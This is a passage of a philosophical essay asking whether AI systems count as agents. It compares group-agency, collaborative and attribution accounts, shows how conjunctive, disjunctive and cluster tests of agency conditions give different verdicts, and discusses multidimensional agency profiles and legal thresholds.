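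*The Cartesian Cut* treats the separation as a design choice with advantages and disadvantages. One advantage is that people can monitor the system more easily, because they can read and restrict what crosses the boundary. The separation would also be a weak reason to deny that the whole system is an agent. About two-thirds of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and comparatively few nerve fibres connect the arms to its brain, but an octopus is still acting when it opens a jar. A critic can answer that the octopus's arms and brain developed together, while a programmer wrote the stopping rule separately. But engineers could train future systems to manage their own memory and decide when to stop, which would make the separation much less sharp.

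### Dividing up the work of an agent

To act effectively, an agent needs goals, some awareness of its situation, the ability to plan and the ability to carry out its plans. In a cat these are tangled together, but among people they often come from different sources. A runner who consults a coach sets her own goal, describes her own situation and does the running, while the coach supplies only the plan. A patient who treats himself at home on his doctor's advice gets both the assessment of his situation and the plan from her. The executor of a will supplies everything except the goals, which come from the person who died.

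We have no trouble saying who acts in these cases. The runner runs, and the executor sells the house. The dead man supplied the goals but does nothing, so supplying the goals isn't enough to make someone the agent. (The executor presumably has reasons of his own for taking on the job, which a defender of the goal-dependence test would think important.)

In software, the goal, the information about the world, the planning and the action can each come from a separate system. A shop might keep its goal in a text file, track its stock with one program, ask a language model for plans and have another program place the orders. The model wouldn't need any goals of its own. It could answer the question "What would achieve this goal in this situation?" without having the goal, just as a householder can work out how a burglar would get in without wanting a burglary. In practice, though, it may be hard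 to build a very good planner that has picked up no goals of its own.

If anything in the shop's arrangement is an agent, it is probably the whole arrangement. Finding no goals in the language model would not show that the whole has none. If somebody changed the file from "keep the shelves full" to "clear the old stock", the orders would change to suit the new goal. That is evidence of goal-directed behaviour by the whole, though it doesn't show that the whole has beliefs or intentions.

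### Companies as agents

Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a company can be an agent distinct from the people who work for it. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that if we can't explain the behaviour of a group or an AI system without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe that it is one. Economists, for example, explain what a firm does by supposing that it is trying to maximise its profits. The argument doesn't apply to the pedestrians in a street, because we explain nothing more by treating them as a single agent. According to List, it doesn't apply to a strike either, because the agents are still the individual workers.

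A group can hold a view that none of its members holds. Suppose three directors agree that their company should open a new shop only if demand is high, the rent is affordable and enough workers are available. Each director doubts a different one of these conditions. They vote on the three conditions separately, and each passes by two votes to one. If the company's rule is to follow these votes, it will open the shop, although every director thinks it shouldn't.

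List regards group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence in which the hardware is people and their organisation instead of electronics. This suggests a reply to the arguments from dependence. A company's accounts mean something only because people read them in a certain way, its founders gave it its purpose, and it would stop working if everyone stayed at home. If some companies are agents anyway, depending on people for content, goals and maintenance doesn't seem to prevent something from being an agent.

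A sceptic can deny that companies are agents. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, questions whether groups really exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's evolutionary account of how people coordinate their intentions. On a view like this, the shop opened because three people kept to a voting rule they had accepted, and we may not also need the company's own intention to explain why it opened.

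List also has a moral motive for recognising group agents. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people, an inquiry found the company sloppy from top to bottom, but the courts held no one responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. Treating the company itself as responsible would have filled this gap in responsibility. That may be a good reason to fine companies, but wanting someone to blame is not evidence that a company acts.

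Someone who accepts that companies are agents can still object that companies, unlike AI systems, are made of agents. List acknowledges that people make up a company but only cause an AI system to exist. He thinks this difference leaves an AI system *more* independent of people than a company is. A company's members determine what it does by acting within its structure, whereas an AI system's designers only influence what it does. Parents likewise help shape who their daughter becomes, but as an adult she is an agent distinct from them.

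The example of the company is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks an AI system's actions are really its designers' actions. It is less helpful against content dependence. A company's accounts have only borrowed meaning, but the company includes accountants who understand them. If nothing in an AI system understands anything, the example doesn't show that the system can be an agent.

Agents don't have to be made of agents, since people are made of neurons, which aren't agents. But a company's agency may depend on the agency of its members. If we replaced the three directors with gauges that measure demand, rent and the supply of workers, and kept the rule about when to open a shop, the result would seem no more of an agent than a thermostat. The company apparently looked like an agent largely because of its directors' judgement.

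The comparison is also imperfect for maintenance dependence, because the employees who keep a company running are part of it, so it partly maintains itself. The comparison works best for goal dependence. A charitable foundation may still pursue the purpose its founder chose a century ago. If the foundation is an agent, it is one even though someone else gave it its purpose.

### A child raking leaves

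The largest candidate for the agent is the system together with the people who direct it. In Deborah Johnson's version, the whole consists of designer, artefact and user. Nyholm (2017) gives a more modest version in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*. He accepts that self-driving cars are agents and denies only that they act independently.

Nyholm distinguishes several grades of agency. The simplest agents pursue goals within a limited domain, using representations of their surroundings. More advanced ones also follow rules, and some do so under a supervisor who can stop them or take over. Responsible agents can understand criticism of what they do, and defend or change it. A self-driving car uses its sensors to reach its destination, obeys traffic laws and can be overruled by people, so he credits it with every grade except responsible agency. He excluded that partly because a car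 can't discuss its reasons. Language models now produce such discussions, so the dispute about them is whether they understand the reasons or only imitate understanding.

Nyholm compares a child who plays with her toys while her parents watch with a child who rakes leaves because a parent told her to. The first child acts on her own, though under supervision. The second collaborates with the parent, who set the goal and makes sure she does the job properly. Nyholm thinks a self-driving car is like the second child, because its passenger chooses the destination while designers and lawmakers decide how safely it must drive. If the passenger owns the car and the manufacturer keeps updating its software, the car may be collaborating with both.

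Köhler objected that collaboration requires a shared intention, which a car and its passenger need not have. Nyholm could reply that he means collaboration under someone's authority, as in an army. Köhler considers this reply using the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro's account of such cases. On that account, the subordinate fits her plans to her superior's orders, but the two must still intend to act together. Other theories are even less favourable to Nyholm. Margaret Gilbert holds that people who act together have obligations to one another, so on her view a car that can't have obligations can't act together with anyone.

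Even if Nyholm is right about collaboration, the child is still an agent, and she is the one who rakes the leaves. Her raking is still an action when we treat her and the parent as a pair. Likewise, treating Sumner and his software as a pair doesn't settle whether the software acted.

Whether someone acts independently can also change without any change in her. If the parent goes indoors and forgets about the leaves, the child may go on raking exactly as before, but nobody is supervising her now. Nyholm limits his account to machines that people can control, update or stop, and he allows that a machine beyond anyone's control would need a different account. So his account is more about the relation between people and a machine than about whether the machine can act.

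### Agency as something people attribute

Timaite and Castelle (2025), writing from a sociological perspective in *Agents Without Agency*, reject the assumption that agency is a property of an individual person or machine. They argue that something is an agent because others treat it as one, so its status can vary with the observer and the social or legal setting. On this view, it is a mistake to say that AI systems are gaining "more" agency, because agency is not something we could measure inside them.

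Timaite and Castelle draw on the linguistic anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who describe agency in terms of flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the capacity to control one's behaviour, design it to achieve something and anticipate how others will react. Accountability is about whether others praise or blame the behaviour, and whether they think one has a right or a duty to do it. Several parties can share both. A man walking down the street controls his own legs and answers for where he goes. When he drives, some of the control depends on the car, and if the car drives itself, people may disagree about whether he or the manufacturer should answer for a crash.

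Timaite and Castelle suggest asking users whether they would blame an AI agent for a failure, expect it to answer for its actions, or give it a present and expect one in return. If these ideas sound absurd, people don't yet treat such systems as agents in the full social sense. They see researchers who test language models for deception as an exception, because these researchers already attribute intentions and obligations to the models. Timaite and Castelle also worry that companies could use talk of AI agency to avoid blame for their products. They don't rule out that machines could be agents, but they expect talk of AI agency to make sense only once people or laws consistently hold the systems accountable.

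But people can hold something accountable by mistake. The ancient travel writer Pausanias tells of a man on the island of Thasos who whipped a statue of a dead athlete every night until it fell and killed him. His sons prosecuted the statue for murder, and the Thasians threw it into the sea. But the statue had killed the man only in the loose sense in which a volcano destroys a village. If the Thasians were wrong to hold the statue accountable, something about the statue, apart from how they treated it, must have made them wrong.

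Timaite and Castelle could answer that the statue had no flexibility, since it didn't control its fall or design the fall to achieve anything. This is a good answer, but it relies on what the statue could do, not on what anyone attributed to it. A person and a machine may have flexibility together that neither has alone, but we still have to find out whether they do. A cat that opens a cupboard in an empty house also seems to act, although nobody is there to hold it accountable.

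Timaite and Castelle deny that today's systems are agents in the social sense, but they mostly ask when people treat a machine as an agent rather than whether it acts. When people do so is a useful question for anyone who writes laws or designs products, and its answer may change even if the machines stay the same.

*Behind the Paper*, an author's account of a framework for "human–AI co-agency", makes a similar change more openly. The framework's questions are who takes the initiative, how much the system may decide, who oversees it and who is responsible. We could largely answer these questions about the Bun project without deciding whether the software acted. Sumner started the work, left most of the coding decisions to the software, watched the results and decided when to merge them. A manager might not need to know more, but a philosopher could still ask whether Claude discarded the code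 or was only the means by which the code got lost.

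## Requiring every condition, any one, or a degree of each

Two people can agree on every fact about Sumner's software and still disagree about whether it is an agent, because they combine the conditions for agency differently. On Cossette-Lefebvre's account, as Facal reports it, AI agents are interactive and adaptive but not self-directed, so they meet two of his three conditions. They count as agents if two conditions are enough, but not if all three are required.

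### Combining the conditions

Suppose C₁, C₂ and so on up to Cₙ are the conditions on a list, and x is the thing we want to classify. Writing "∧" for "and" and "∨" for "or", we can state three simple tests:

- The conjunctive test requires every condition: x is an agent if and only if C₁(x) ∧ C₂(x) ∧ … ∧ Cₙ(x).
- The disjunctive test requires at least one: x is an agent if and only if C₁(x) ∨ C₂(x) ∨ … ∨ Cₙ(x).
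- The cluster test requires enough of them: x is an agent if and only if it meets at least k of the n conditions.

The cluster test is the same as the conjunctive test if k equals n, and the same as the disjunctive test if k equals 1.

Something that fails one condition of the conjunctive test is not an agent, whatever else it can do, while meeting one condition of the disjunctive test is enough to establish agency. If a cluster test requires three conditions out of five, meeting three establishes agency and failing three rules it out.

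This explains why some arguments about AI make no progress. A sceptic who says that AI systems aren't agents because people gave them their goals is using a test that requires every condition, so one failure is enough to rule them out. A defender who answers that the systems plan, learn and correct their own mistakes hasn't met her objection, because those successes don't make up for the failure. He has to show either that the systems do have goals of their own or that agents don't need them.

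A test that requires every condition isn't always strict. Floridi and Sanders require all three of their conditions, and a spam filter can meet them. If a list has only one condition, the three tests are equivalent. In *Social Agency for Artifacts*, Symons and Abumusab (2024) quote a one-condition definition from the philosopher Kenneth Himma, on which something is an agent if and only if it can have intentional states, such as beliefs and desires, that directly cause what it does.

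### Seven cases

The table applies five conditions to seven things. "Own ends" means having at least one end that isn't merely somebody else's. "Unity over time" means remaining one system that doesn't keep undoing its own work. A cell is disputed if philosophers give conflicting answers, or if the answer depends on how strictly we read the condition.

| | Adaptive goal pursuit | Beliefs and desires | Own ends | Self-maintenance | Unity over time |
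|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Disputed | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bacterium | Yes | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Robot vacuum | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
| Infant | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Company | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Chess engine | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | No | Yes |
| Current AI agent | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

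The thermostat, the bacterium and the chess engine fail the conjunctive test, which requires every condition, because each clearly lacks at least one. A healthy adult human would pass, but none of the infant, the company, the robot vacuum and the AI agent clearly passes. On a cluster test that requires three conditions, the bacterium, the infant and the company are agents, the thermostat is not, and the robot vacuum, the chess engine and the AI agent are unclear. All seven pass the disjunctive test, which requires only one condition.

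The thermostat passes only because it has unity over time, which a boulder also has. Unity is reasonable to require alongside other conditions, but nobody would think it enough by itself. So a list of conditions that works as a test when all are required may not work when any one is enough. Without unity on the list, the thermostat and the chess engine become disputed cases, and the other five still pass.

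The AI agent gets fewer clear "yes" answers in the table than the robot vacuum because Perrier and Bennett, among others, doubt that it remains one thing over time. They think language model agents struggle to meet any criteria of agency, including those that allow for degrees. Yet a coding agent pursues its goals far more flexibly than a robot vacuum does, which the table can't show because both get a "yes" for adaptive goal pursuit.

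People who agree on the conditions and how to combine them can also disagree about which ones a system meets. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, applied the three conditions from *Defining Agency* to AI systems and concluded that the systems meet all three. Barandiaran and Almendros applied the same conditions to language models and found that the models fail two and partly fail the third. Longin thinks an AI system "trivially" meets the normativity condition because its programmers gave it something to achieve, such as making fewer errors. But he describes the condition as requiring norms that the system itself generates, and it isn't obvious that a programmed goal qualifies.

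Symons and Abumusab face a similar difficulty when they argue that chatbots meet the condition because built-in rules shape their side of a conversation. One of their examples is Sparrow, a chatbot with 23 such rules. Barandiaran would say that these are the company's norms, not the chatbot's. He and his critics are using the same name for different tests.

### How much the choice of test matters

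We can put numbers on the difference between the tests. Suppose a woman is sure that a coding agent pursues goals adaptively, but is unsure about the other four conditions in the table. For each of them, her credence (how probable she thinks it is) that the system meets the condition is 0.6. If she treats the four as independent, so that learning about one tells her nothing about the others, then:

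P(all four) = 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13

P(at least one) = 1 − (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) ≈ 0.97

If she requires every condition, she should be fairly confident that the system is not an agent, but if she thinks any one of the four is enough, she should be almost certain that it is. If she uses a cluster test that requires three of the five conditions, the probability that the system is an agent is about 0.82, because it already meets one condition and needs only two more.

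The four conditions are probably not independent. Someone who becomes convinced that language models understand nothing will lose confidence that they have beliefs, and perhaps also that they have ends of their own. Without the assumption of independence, a credence of 0.6 in each condition tells us much less:

- The probability that the system meets all four could be anything from 0 to 0.6.
- The probability that it meets at least one could be anything from 0.6 to 1.

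The probability that the system meets all four conditions can't be higher than 0.6, because meeting all four can't be more likely than meeting any one of them. It is 0 if the woman is sure that the system fails at least one condition but doesn't know which. The probability that the system meets at least one condition can't be lower than 0.6, and it is 1 if she is sure that the system meets at least one.

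If the four conditions are always either all met or all unmet, both probabilities are 0.6 and it makes no difference which test she uses. Something like this may be true of most familiar animals. A cat pursues goals, wants things for itself, keeps itself alive and remains the same cat, so we can call it an agent without deciding which of these matters. But engineers can build systems that have only some of these features, and we have to decide which features matter before we can say whether those systems are agents.

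The result also depends on the number of conditions. If a system has a 0.6 probability of meeting each of eight independent conditions, the probability that it meets all of them falls to about 0.02, and the probability that it meets at least one rises above 0.99. So a sceptic who requires every condition can make agency look unlikely by adding more, and an enthusiast who requires only one can make it look nearly certain in the same way, without either learning anything about AI.

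### Infants, jade and depression

A test that requires every condition is attractive because each condition rules out something that shouldn't count. Requiring beliefs rules out thermostats, and requiring that the beliefs cause the behaviour in the right way rules out the climber whose hand slackens. But each added condition may also rule out something that does act. Symons and Abumusab ask whether dolphins, bonobos and human infants would count as agents on the definitions philosophers usually give, and whether even adults always would. Philip Brey, for example, holds that actions depend on rational thought and self-interested judgement. That could exclude a small child who grabs another child's toy because she wants to play with it, though she grabs it on purpose even if she has no idea what will happen next.

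Symons and Abumusab take such cases to count against all "threshold" accounts, which use a fixed set of conditions to separate agents from everything else. I think the cases count only against thresholds that are set too high. The three conditions that Symons and Abumusab apply to chatbots also form a threshold, since Barandiaran and his colleagues meant each to be necessary, and an infant meets all three. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also offer a threshold account, in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, and it doesn't take adult humans as its standard. Their test is whether a system's actions and goals always depend on its surroundings, the history it has access to and the repertoire of behaviour it has built up.

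If meeting any one condition is enough, the infant and the bonobo easily qualify as agents, but the word may also cover very different things. Symons and Abumusab quote a textbook by the computer scientists David Poole and Alan Mackworth that includes worms, dogs, thermostats, airplanes, companies and countries among its examples of agents. It is hard to think of much that all of these share but a volcano lacks.

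The word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look alike but have different chemical compositions. A jeweller can define jade as either one, but a chemist who has tested jadeite can't assume that nephrite will behave the same way. Similarly, if bacteria count as agents because they maintain themselves and companies count because they pursue goals, what we learn about the agency of bacteria may not apply to companies. An either-or definition is still good enough when we only need a rule for some purpose. A museum can give free entry to anyone under 18 or over 65 without assuming that children and pensioners have anything else in common.

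A cluster test is a compromise, and doctors use similar tests. The standard American manual for diagnosing mental disorders requires at least five of nine symptoms for major depression, and one of the five must be low mood or loss of interest. No single symptom is necessary, so an unusual patient can still get a diagnosis. But two patients with the same diagnosis may share only one symptom. Likewise, if a system had to meet three of five conditions to count as an agent, two agents might share only one. We would also need a reason to require three rather than two or four, and to give each condition the same weight.

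### What would justify a list

A list of conditions for agency should have some support apart from its verdict on AI. One modest check is whether the list was drawn up with other cases in mind. Barandiaran and his colleagues published their conditions in 2009, when no chatbot could hold much of a conversation, and their main example was a bacterium, so they can hardly have chosen the conditions to exclude language models. A sceptic who adds a new requirement whenever a machine meets the last one is in a weaker position, though the newest requirement might still be correct.

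It would be better to show that the conditions belong together. Chai and Railton try to do this for seven capacities:

- representing its surroundings, its own state and what it could do
- having or acquiring goals, and using its resources to pursue them
- working out how much it can expect to gain from each thing it might do
- choosing and starting to do something on that basis
- planning a series of steps and monitoring its own progress
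- learning when things don't turn out as it expected
- doing all this more or less independently

They call these capacities a connected "functional kind" because together they let a system pursue a goal over time in changing circumstances. A system can learn from a surprise only if it expected something, and it can expect to gain from an action only if it has a picture of its situation and a goal. They also think this helps explain how agency evolved. Even the earliest agents had to find food and avoid danger, and a creature that acts, checks the result and adjusts is well equipped to do so.

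This is a good reason to keep the seven on one list, since together they explain why some things succeed at tasks where others only drift. But the list may describe what makes something good at solving problems. A sceptic can agree that the capacities form a kind and deny that the kind is agency. Chai and Railton leave some room for this view. They treat it as an open question whether artificial agents would need consciousness and emotion to solve as wide a range of problems as humans do, but they don't argue that acting itself requires either.

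Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, defends a different list on the grounds that it is useful. He wants an account of agency to stay close to how people already use the word, to be precise enough that we can test for agency, and to be informative about how systems differ. It should also serve a purpose that words like "intelligence" and "sentience" don't already serve. Finally, it shouldn't tie agency to a particular origin or material, because an account that excluded all AI systems couldn't describe how they differ from one another.

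The requirement that a concept of agency describe differences among machines will not persuade someone like Jaeger, who thinks that agency depends on how living things make themselves. A concept of digestion that excludes every machine can't describe those differences either, and that isn't a flaw in the concept. Dung allows that investigation might show that agency depends on a system's origin or material. He also leaves open whether the usefulness of his list is evidence that it captures the nature of agency, or is all we should ask of it. If usefulness is enough, an engineer and a biologist could both be right to use different lists.

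### Profiles and levels

Dung doesn't use his list as a pass mark. He treats each item as a dimension on which a system can score higher or lower, and calls the set of scores its agency profile. The five dimensions, with his examples of things that have at least a little of each, are:

- Goal-directedness: seeking out some states and avoiding others. All living things do this, and so do chess engines.
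- Autonomy: starting to behave without a prompt, and at higher levels relying more on learning than on what a designer built in. All animals have some, as do programs that learn to play games.
- Efficacy: affecting the world without someone else's help. Animals and goal-directed robots can do this.
- Planning: doing something now because it will help later, where the system has learned that it will. Scrub jays and systems trained by reinforcement learning are examples.
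- Intentionality: acting for reasons, which for Dung may require being able to reflect on them. Humans can do this, and perhaps some intelligent animals.

Unlike the table of seven cases, a profile can show that two systems both pursue goals but to very different degrees. It also removes the need to say which is more of an agent overall. Dung thinks that A has more agency than B only if A scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A cat starts moving whenever it likes, while a coding agent waits for a request but can then work through a much longer plan, so neither seems to have more agency than the other.

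A woman with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving her eyes, scores lower than other people on efficacy but not on anything else. Dung gave language models no efficacy, because they only produce text, and no autonomy, because they wait for a prompt. He was discussing models without tools. Sumner's software changed files by itself, so it would score higher on efficacy, even though the language model inside it still only produced text.

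Dung's profile still includes a yes-or-no test. Something is not an agent if it falls below the minimum on all five dimensions, so reaching the minimum on any one is enough. But he also holds that nothing can score above zero on the other four unless it has some goal-directedness. A robot that chose its movements at random would move by itself and might knock over a lamp, but he gives it no credit for autonomy or efficacy because it has no goal. Meeting any of the five conditions therefore requires goal-directedness, so for Dung, as for Orseau and Kenton, whether something is an agent at all depends only on whether it pursues goals. By this test, a bacterium and a chess engine are agents, but a pocket calculator is not, because there is no state it keeps trying to reach.

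Chai and Railton also speak of agential profiles, and give a low one to the larva of a sponge. It has barely the beginnings of a nervous system and can't plan, but it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. As with the robot vacuum, they see little reason not to call the larva an agent, as long as we keep its limits in mind. They think a light switch that responds to motion has only the most basic kind of agency, if any. They suggest that systems with similar profiles might form natural groups, each a different type of agent.

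Other writers prefer levels to dimensions. Jeff Sebo distinguished three in Montreal: minimal agency, intentional agency and rational agency, which adds the ability to reflect on one's beliefs and desires and revise them for reasons. Each level includes the one below, so the three are in effect tests that require every condition on a list, and the list grows with each level. A cat probably has intentional agency but not rational agency. Sebo advised asking which of these capacities AI systems have, and which capacity matters to the moral question at hand, rather than whether the systems are "really" agents.

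Longin's proposal is similar. He calls the standard theory of action the narrow notion of agency and Barandiaran's theory the broad one. He objects that neither can be used to distinguish between AI systems, because the narrow notion excludes all of them and the broad notion includes all of them. He treats the two as the top and bottom of a scale and looks for steps in between. One step he suggests is a "minimal theory of mind". Suppose a toddler sees her father put his keys in a drawer and leave, and then sees her mother move them. If she expects him to look in the drawer, she has kept track of what he wants and where he last saw it. According to the researchers who developed the idea, she can do this without understanding what a belief is.

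Tracking others' aims is an odd grade of agency, because it concerns understanding what others do, not acting oneself. On Longin's scale, a program that did nothing but track others' aims could outrank a spider that hunts alone and may never track anyone's. A single scale works only if the capacities on it come in a fixed order, and we have no reason to expect that of machines. Dung's separate dimensions don't require such an order.

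*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) also avoids a yes-or-no definition of agency. It identifies four characteristics that tend to increase agency, "particularly in combination": goal-directedness, long-term planning, directness of impact (which resembles Dung's efficacy) and underspecification, the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. For example, a more agentic system could review the literature on a subject given only the subject, whereas someone using a search engine must choose the papers, read them and take notes.

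Chan and colleagues' wording again raises the problem of how to combine conditions. They say that many factory robots are highly autonomous but "do not have agency". Suppose we score a welding robot from 0 to 1 on each characteristic. It might get 1 for directness, 0.8 for goal-directedness and 0.6 for planning, but 0 for underspecification, because its programmers specify every movement. The average is 0.6, which suggests a fair amount of agency. Multiplying the scores gives 0, which matches Chan and colleagues' verdict. Multiplying treats each characteristic as necessary, as a conjunctive test does, while averaging lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another, as a cluster test does. They give no formula, but their verdict on the robots requires something closer to multiplication.

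### Whether a profile answers the question

Chan and colleagues speak of agency for a practical reason. They want to counter the idea, which they find in Johnson and Verdicchio, that designers control everything their systems do. They argue that if we assume AI systems can't have agency, we may not notice when we hand over our own. They insist that speaking of agency shifts no responsibility from people to machines, and point out that an employer can be liable for carelessly hiring someone who then causes harm. A profile of how far a system meets each condition is enough for this purpose. If a company knows how much its system decides without instructions, it knows where to look for problems, whether or not the system is "really" an agent.

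Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, goes further in the same direction. He holds that such systems are "neither traditional tools nor full-blown agents", and sets aside the question of whether the word "agent" applies. His main example is a program that recommends videos. On his eight dimensions it scores high for pursuing a goal and for having parts that work together, moderately well for learning and flexibility, and very low for having a body and reflecting on its aims. (He calls the scores rough estimates.)

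According to Crook, people mostly recognise agents by their bodies and by the way they move by themselves. We are careful around a growling dog because we notice that it wants something. The video program has no body to notice, but it is good at keeping people watching, which may be bad for them. People are therefore not wary of it *because* it lacks some features of agency and has others, which neither a plain yes or no nor a single score could explain. Crook admits that there is only suggestive evidence that users would come to less harm if they recognised what they were dealing with. He also does not claim that the program's unusual profile is the whole explanation, and it can't be, since slot machines keep people playing for longer than they would like and have almost none of the program's abilities.

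Legal and ethical questions sometimes require a yes or no answer. Symons and Abumusab discuss a Tesla that crashes while driving itself. Whether we count one agent in the car or two affects how we divide the blame. They would say how far the car made its own decisions and in which settings, since it may cope well on a motorway and badly in a crowded city. Yet they accept that someone "either is or is not morally responsible". A jury may put 70 per cent of the blame on one driver and 30 per cent on another, but it must first decide who can be blamed at all.

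The law often turns a matter of degree into a yes or no by setting a threshold. A driver's blood alcohol concentration can take any value, and legislators choose the value at which driving becomes an offence. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes three dimensions that a regulator could use in this way: how rigidly a system keeps its preferences from one task to the next, how far it proceeds without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal when its first attempts fail. A legislature could require a licence for any system above a certain score. That would determine whether a company needs a licence but not whether its system acts, just as the alcohol limit does not determine when a person becomes drunk.

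The line between agents and instruments may also depend on the purpose of drawing it. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) separates legal from moral agency, individual from collective agency, and human from non-human agency, and sorts the eight resulting combinations into conventional, contested and controversial. The typology allows a court to treat an AI system as an individual legal agent without assuming that it is a moral agent. A judge and a moral philosopher could therefore both be right while giving opposite answers about whether the same system is an agent.

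None of this settles whether the software on the Bun project acted. Searle could accept every score Dung would give it for planning and efficacy and still say that it never acts for a reason of its own. For him, its lack of understanding makes it a very sophisticated instrument, rather than an agent with a low score on one of five dimensions. People who agree on a system's profile can therefore disagree about whether it acts, just as people who agree on Cossette-Lefebvre's three conditions can.

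Sebo might answer that once we know the whole profile, there is nothing left to find out. If we know how mature a seventeen-year-old is, what she has lived through and what the law lets her do, there may be no further fact about whether she is "really" an adult. But a woman is either pregnant or not, whatever her symptoms. Human action is more like adulthood in at least some cases. When a man drums his fingers through a dull meeting, it isn't clear whether he is doing it or it is happening to him. Still, a woman clearly acts when she raises her hand to greet a friend and doesn't act at all when a magnetic pulse lifts it, and the existence of borderline cases doesn't show that these two differ only in degree.
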